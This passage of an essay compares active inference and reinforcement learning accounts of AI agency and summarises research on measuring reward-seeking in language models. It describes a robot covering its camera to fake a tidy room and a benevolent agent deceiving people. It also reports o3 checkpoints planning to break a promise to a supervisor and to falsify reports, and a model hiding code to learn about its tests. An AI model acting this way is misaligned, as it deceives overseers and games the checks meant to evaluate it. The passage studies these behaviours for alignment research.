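Suppose the agent gives the second explanation a probability of 0.1, earns 0.8 per step by doing its job, and expects to earn 1 per step by controlling the signal if that explanation is right. With 1,000 steps left, a one-step trial risks at most 0.8 and has an expected gain of about 20. The trial would succeed, because the agent receives the signal as its reward. Cohen and colleagues' argument depends on a few assumptions. It applies to agents that plan to obtain reward, which a trained network does not necessarily do.

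An active inference agent needs no reward signal, but if its preferences concern observations, it can satisfy them by controlling its own senses. Suppose a robot faces a messy room and its preferences assign probability 0.99 to seeing a tidy one. It can clean the room, which works nine times in ten, or cover its camera with a photograph of a tidy room.

| Plan | Chance of seeing a tidy room | Chance of a tidy room | G, preferences over observations | G, preferences over the room |
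|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.144 | 0.144 |
| Cover the camera | 1 | 0 | 0.010 | 4.605 |

If its preferences are over observations, the robot covers its camera with the photograph. The information term favours cleaning and then looking, which provides 0.325 nats while the photograph provides none, but the photograph's advantage in pragmatic value is larger, at 0.460.

If the preferences concern the room itself, the robot cleans, because its model predicts that the room behind the photograph will still be messy. Active inference models usually treat an agent's body as part of the outside world, so they can naturally represent a covered camera as a separate state. A reinforcement learning designer can get the same protection by rewarding the inferred state of the room. The protection comes from defining the goal over the world rather than the signal, whether the designer writes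 it as a reward or a probability.

Preferences over states protect the robot only if its states represent what the designer thinks they represent. A network trained only on images from an uncovered camera has not been trained to distinguish a tidy room from a picture of one. It may represent both with the same state, and the robot would then have no reason to prefer cleaning the room to covering the camera with a picture. This is the ambiguity that Cohen and colleagues describe, but here it arises in the world model.

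An agent that learns its preferences may also have a reason to manipulate them. In Da Costa and colleagues' algorithm, an agent infers its preferences from its history so far and uses them to judge its plans, which resembles judging the future by the current reward function. If it instead judged later steps by the preferences it would have by then, it could gain by arranging to learn preferences that are easy to satisfy.

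### Curiosity as a safeguard and as a hazard

*Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* gives the example of an assistant that asks about a request before acting on it. Suppose an assistant is 80% sure which of two files a user wants to delete. Deleting the right one is worth 1, deleting the wrong one is worth −10, and asking first carries a penalty of 0.5. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 − 2 = −1.2, and asking first has an expected value of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so a reward planner asks even without a curiosity bonus.

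If the designer underestimates the harm and assigns −1 to the wrong deletion, acting at once is worth 0.6 and the reward planner no longer asks. An active inference agent also counts the 0.500 nats of information that asking would provide about what the user wants. With a preference scale of 1, this raises its score for asking to 1.0, so it still asks despite the designer's mistake.

But this works only if the assistant has no other way to find out, because the information term is no larger for a question than for an experiment that reveals just as much. If the user would complain about a wrong deletion, deleting a file and watching the reaction provides the same 0.500 nats. Acting then scores 1.1, so the assistant deletes the file.

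Seeking information can lead an agent to run experiments nobody wanted. If a command on a live system has eight equally likely effects, running it provides 2.079 nats of information. With a preference scale of 1, a curious agent would accept up to about 2.08 units of expected harm to learn the effect. An agent that is curious about people might likewise read their private messages. The designer can penalise such actions, raise the preference scale or count only information about chosen variables. Each remedy requires the designer to anticipate some of what the agent might investigate, much as designing a reward function requires anticipating how an agent might exploit it.

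### A proposal for aligned agents

Da Costa and colleagues propose that an agent should learn models of other agents as well as of objects, a task they call structure learning. In active inference, a person's world model contains the person's preferences, so an agent that inferred this model could act to fulfil those preferences. Da Costa and colleagues define a person's well-being as the log-probability of the person's data under the person's own model, and harm as its negative, which makes harm the same quantity as surprise.

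As an illustration, they sketch a version of the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human or let one come to harm. The agent scores its actions by

G = KL(P(h | a) ‖ P(h)) + E[−log P(o | h)]

where h is the person's harm, a is the action and P(h) is a preference distribution that favours low harm. The second term gives the agent a reason to seek clear evidence of how the person is doing. With several people, the agent could have the same preference for each of them. Da Costa and colleagues suggest that it would learn to obey orders and protect itself when doing so reduces harm.

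The definition of harm also has to deal with the fact that people can want what they don't expect. Someone with chronic pain may expect pain tomorrow with probability 0.9. If the model records this expectation, it assigns a harm of 0.105 nats to a painful day and 2.303 nats to a day of relief. Da Costa and colleagues intend the model to describe how things should be from the person's point of view. The agent then has to separate what people want from what they expect, using behaviour that may fit several combinations of the two.

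The risk term causes a further difficulty because it is lowest when the agent matches a preferred distribution of harm, which may not minimise harm. Da Costa and colleagues suggest preferences that decay exponentially as harm increases. With three levels of harm, 0, 1 and 2, such a distribution might assign them probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. An action that guarantees no harm then has a risk of 0.408 nats, while one that causes harm with these probabilities has a risk of zero, so the agent would prefer the harmful action. A steeper distribution makes the preferred chance of harm tiny, while minimising expected harm instead removes the preference for any harm.

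An agent could also reduce a person's surprise by controlling what the person sees, as the robot did with its own camera. Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge that even a benevolent agent might deceive people or override explicit orders if this improved people's well-being. They therefore recommend limiting such agents' power to intervene until the agents understand human well-being better than people do, but they do not explain how anyone would verify this.

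The proposal is presented as a research roadmap. AXIOM demonstrates some of the structure learning, but its games contain no people whose preferences it must infer. The proposal also requires the ability to represent agents whose models differ from one's own, which "remains to be developed". A first test could pair an agent with simulated people whose wants and expectations differ, and give the agent the option of deceiving them.

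## Interpreting systems that have already been trained

A researcher who wants to know what a trained machine pursues faces the same problem as an agent that must infer what people want from their behaviour. Training favours behaviour that scores well, and several different goals can produce the same behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes two well-known cases. A game-playing agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right instead, and a network trained to detect pneumonia learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray.

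Under both accounts of agency, a trained network that chooses actions without computing a score for them may have learned something other than the objective it was trained on. Suppose a designer trained such a network to choose plans with low expected free energy, in mazes where a lamp always showed the way. The network might learn only to visit lamps, and it would then keep visiting a broken lamp that provides no information.

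### One behaviour, several explanations

Suppose an agent chooses between the two arms of a maze and goes left 73% of the time. Perhaps it has a reward of 1 for entering the left arm, 0 for entering the right, and no interest in food. Or perhaps it is an active inference agent with a preferred probability of 0.881 for finding food and 0.119 for finding an empty arm, and it believes that the food is on the left with probability 0.75. The expected free energy of going left is then lower by

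(0.75 − 0.25) × log(0.881/0.119) = 1 nat

Either arm would reveal where the food is, so the information gain is the same for both. If both agents choose at random with probabilities proportional to e to the power of the score (reward for one, −G for the other), both go left 73% of the time. An observer can tell them apart by letting them see the food before they move:

| What the agent sees | Chance of going left if it wants the left arm | Chance of going left if it wants food |
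|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73% | 73% |
| Food on the left | 73% | 88% |
| Food on the right | 73% | 12% |

This test can distinguish a goal from a belief, but not a reward from a preferred probability, because an agent with a reward of 2 for food and the same belief and rule for choosing would match the last column in every row.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research apply the same logic to language models. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs. The researchers call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This definition excludes a model that earns high reward without considering where reward comes from.

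The researchers trained models on thousands of synthetic documents, such as memos, news articles and training manuals, written as if certain facts were true. The documents described what a grader rewards but never how models behave, so a model could not just imitate behaviour it had read about. The researchers did not describe the grader's preferences in the prompt because a capable model may recognise such a prompt as a test. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and wrote the code it thought users would want.

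An early version of the method described only one party's preferences. It failed because a model that learned that the grader liked a certain coding style could infer that users liked it too, and adopt it for their sake. The final version therefore gives the grader and users conflicting preferences. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and users prefer double, and another copy learns the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is the difference between the two copies' log-odds of using single quotation marks.

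Suppose the grader's preference shifts the log-odds by g and the users' preference shifts them by u, each in the direction it favours. The gap between the copies is then (g − u) − (u − g) = 2(g − u). A gap of zero could mean that the model gives both parties equal weight or ignores both.

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in most tests, except that the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training, since the original model already favoured the grader.

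They then applied the method to four checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gaps in favour of the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law all grew during the run. Gaps within pairs that did not include the grader changed little. The growth was clear on short programming problems but uncertain on some longer tasks.

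Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

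In one transcript, the late checkpoint produced a reminder that the leadership treats any lie as a failure, an inference that the grader would check whether the code passed its tests, and a plan to make the promise and break it. The same pattern appeared in a task that gave the model an incentive to falsify regulatory reports.

A later checkpoint might also show a larger gap because it learned more from the documents. The flat results for the other pairs do not fully rule this out, because a model that gives users and leadership equal weight would show no gap between them however well it had learned their preferences. Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations, and concluded that none adequately accounts for the change.

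A further check used models that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one coding-style choice, the average shift towards the grader was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b, an open model, and 86 in a version trained to cheat. In another model, Kimi K2.5, training to cheat raised the average shift from 2 points to 15.

Højmark and colleagues cite work in which Anthropic researchers found an internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5. When they suppressed it, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. Such an intervention can show that a representation affects behaviour even if the model never mentions the grader in its written reasoning.

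In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. This was one person's course project on a different model, so it does not overturn the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning does not always produce reward-seeking.

Good behaviour learned through reinforcement learning can also generalise. OpenAI mixed a small amount of training on beneficial traits into a broader run, and the model became more truthful and more open to correction, even in areas the training had not covered. It also did better on dozens of evaluations of deception, reward hacking and other behaviour. Part of this evidence is hard to interpret, because a reward-seeking model that recognised an evaluation would try to do well on it too.

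### Why training might favour reward-seeking

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues ask why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. Their framework, trait selection decomposition, expresses the pressures that training puts on a trait as measurable quantities. They verified it in experiments with different training pipelines and models, and say that these measurements give researchers a shared basis for testing arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

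*Physics of RL*, an essay with a mathematical toy model, argues that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. To see why variety could matter, suppose a training run has 10,000 episodes, split evenly among its environments. A habit that works in only one environment can earn reward in up to 1,000 episodes if there are 10 environments, but in at most 10 episodes if there are 1,000. Working out what the grader rewards can earn reward in all 10,000 episodes in either case.

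In the toy model, reward-seeking can dominate after training even if it was very rare at first, as long as the training is varied enough. Each tenfold drop in the initial probability of reward-seeking multiplies the variety needed by about the same factor. The starting point also matters in Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, where training amplifies dispositions that are already strong, a pattern called "rich-get-richer" dynamics.

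Højmark and colleagues do not distinguish a model that wants reward for its own sake from one that seeks it for some further purpose, such as avoiding modification. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives a reason to expect models that want reward for its own sake. A model with a hidden long-term goal must also check whether pursuing reward still serves that goal. During training it always does, so the check never changes what the model does and might gradually disappear. This argument concerns what training tends to favour, and nobody has yet shown that it describes a large model.

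These results refine Alex Turner's argument that reward is not the optimization target. In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) uses a vocabulary that draws on Turner, in which a cognitive pattern is a computation inside an AI that influences its actions, such as "if trash is in view, grab it". Reward strengthens the patterns that lead to it, as Turner described. But "work out what the grader wants and do it" is also a pattern that reward can strengthen, and such a habit makes reward the target, at least in the situations that trigger it. A trained model may therefore pursue reward even though reward only shapes habits. How much it pursues reward seems to depend on the amount of training, since the early o3 checkpoint did this much less than the late one, and the toy model suggests that variety matters too.

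### Language models as predictors that act

Some researchers think that a language model's initial training in predicting text explains more about it than its later training on reward. In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) describe language models as unusual active inference agents. A language model has a generative model of its inputs, which training improves by reducing prediction error. Its outputs are its actions, because people publish them, follow the plans in them and feed them into other software.

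This reading could explain why language models confidently state falsehoods. Kulveit and colleagues compare the training data to overheard conversations that switch every few minutes between different years, places and speakers. A listener who hears someone draw a sword and denounce heretics cannot tell whether the scene is history, fantasy or a video game, and must consider all three. Someone who learned about the world only this way would find imaginary worlds as real as the actual one. Kulveit and colleagues suggest presenting training documents in a more orderly way and helping models distinguish their own text from the user's.

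According to Kulveit and colleagues, language models in 2023 lacked a tight loop from their actions back to their inputs. A living thing sees the effects of its movements at once, whereas developers trained a new model about once a year and mostly did not use the old model's effects in training it. Kulveit and colleagues foresaw three ways to close the loop, from slowest to fastest: training new models on web pages that contain older models' text, fine-tuning models on their conversations with users, and updating a model continuously as it works. They predicted that a tighter loop would make models more aware of themselves, much as a person watching dozens of security cameras could find themselves on the screens by waving a hand, and that models would begin to change the world to fit their predictions.

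Suppose a model chooses its questions to minimise its error in predicting a user's replies, and it can ask either of two questions. An open question has eight equally likely replies, with an entropy of 2.079 nats. A leading question gets a "yes" 95% of the time and a "no" otherwise, with an entropy of 0.199 nats. The model would ask the leading question.

But closing the loop is not enough to produce this drive. Ordinary training on users' replies adjusts the model to predict the replies it received. It does not reward the model for asking questions whose answers are easy to predict. That would require, for example, using low prediction error as a reward or keeping only the versions of a model whose conversations were most predictable.

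### How far the loop has closed

The answer depends on which loop one means. Within a task, the loop between action and observation has closed. A language model working as an agent runs a program, reads the error message and changes the program, often many times. Højmark and colleagues cite a case that the evaluation group METR found while evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests that would score its work. It acted to obtain an observation that would help it score well, much as the reward planner in the maze visits the lamp.

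The loop also closes during reinforcement learning, where the consequences of a model's actions determine how its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) change. Kulveit and colleagues count this and live web search as minimal versions of the loop, because what a model does after release still does not feed into its training. The slower loop, from a model's behaviour after release to the training of the next model, is the hardest to assess from outside because it depends on which conversations and web pages developers train on.

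But their standard is stricter than active inference requires. The simulated agents in the T-maze count as active inference agents even though they update only their beliefs about where the reward is, not their models of the maze. A language model that keeps its weights fixed but revises its plans as it reads new results has the same kind of loop. It may still lack a preference distribution that explains its choices, and having the loop does not give it one.

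A single set of preferences may not explain everything a model does. In *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)*, the AI safety researcher Yudkowsky (2026) argues that the part of a model that talks to users, and seems to want to obey them, does not appear to control the part that writes code. He compares the talking part to a friendly ambassador who does not know that his government is about to invade. He bases this mainly on his own observation of models in 2026. The o3 transcript about the broken promise fits his argument poorly, because the model planned the promise and the deception together. But if he is right about other cases, the preferences researchers infer from a model's conversation will be a poor guide to its actions.

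### Criteria for agency in AI

Active inference might still help researchers decide what counts as an agent. *Active Inference: A Method for Phenotyping Agency in AI Systems?* (Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, April 2026) proposes three criteria. An agent's actions should be intentional (they come from its beliefs and desires), rational (they follow from its model of the world) and explainable (an observer can trace them to those internal states). An active inference agent meets all three by design, because an observer can inspect its beliefs, its preferences and the score of each plan.

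They measure agency by empowerment, the most information that an agent's choice of action can carry about its next observation. Their example is another T-maze with absorbing arms, one with cheese and the other with a shock. The agent can go left, go right or visit the cue.

| Situation | Actions the agent can tell apart by their results | Empowerment in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Inside an arm | 1 | 0 |
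| At the start | 2 | 1 |
| After seeing the cue | 3 | 1.585 |

At the start, left and right count as one action because each is equally likely to lead to cheese or a shock. After the cue, their expected results differ, which raises empowerment to log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. Wilson and colleagues describe the three levels as low, intermediate and high agency. They suggest that the more empowered an agent is, the more its overseers will have to influence its preferences instead of restraining it from outside.

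The measure reflects the agent's situation more than the agent itself. The same agent has intermediate agency at the start, high agency at the cue and none once it reaches the cheese, although its preferences do not change. A reward planner that visited the cue would get the same scores. The scores also depend on how the designer defines the observations. Wilson and colleagues note that in a standard software version of the maze, where the agent also observes its position, empowerment is already at its maximum at the start.

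The criteria are harder to apply to a trained language model, because nobody wrote down its beliefs and preferences. Wilson and colleagues say that when an active inference agent behaves unexpectedly, the cause lies in its beliefs, preferences or model, never in its way of choosing. An agent that enters an arm without visiting the cue might have drawn a faulty inference, or might like seeing the same thing twice. Both explanations satisfy the criterion of rationality, so an observer cannot use it to choose between them. Højmark and colleagues warn that a language model's written reasoning often does not match its final action, so an observer cannot rely on that reasoning to decide either.

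### Predictions that separate the readings

If a model seeks reward, changing its beliefs about the grader should change its behaviour, even when it has learned nothing new about how models usually act. If it mainly predicts text, new information about how models usually act should change its behaviour, even when its beliefs about the grader stay the same. Højmark and colleagues kept descriptions of models' behaviour out of their documents, but a further experiment could include descriptions that conflict with the grader's preferences. For example, the documents might describe a grader that rewards single quotation marks and models that nearly always use double ones. A reward-seeking model should switch to single quotation marks, and a predictor should use double. The o3 results favour the reward-seeking reading for late checkpoints, because the predictor reading doesn't explain why sensitivity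 to the grader in particular should grow during reinforcement learning.

Whether a model asks an open or a leading question could test the active inference reading, which makes two opposite predictions. A model that acts to reduce its prediction error should ask the leading question. A model that minimises expected free energy should ask the open question if it has no preference among the replies and each reply would tell it a different fact about the user, because the open question offers 2.079 nats of information and the leading question offers 0.199. A reward-seeking model should choose whichever question it expects to score better. If the grader ignores the question and the answer is no use for the task, it should show no preference between them.
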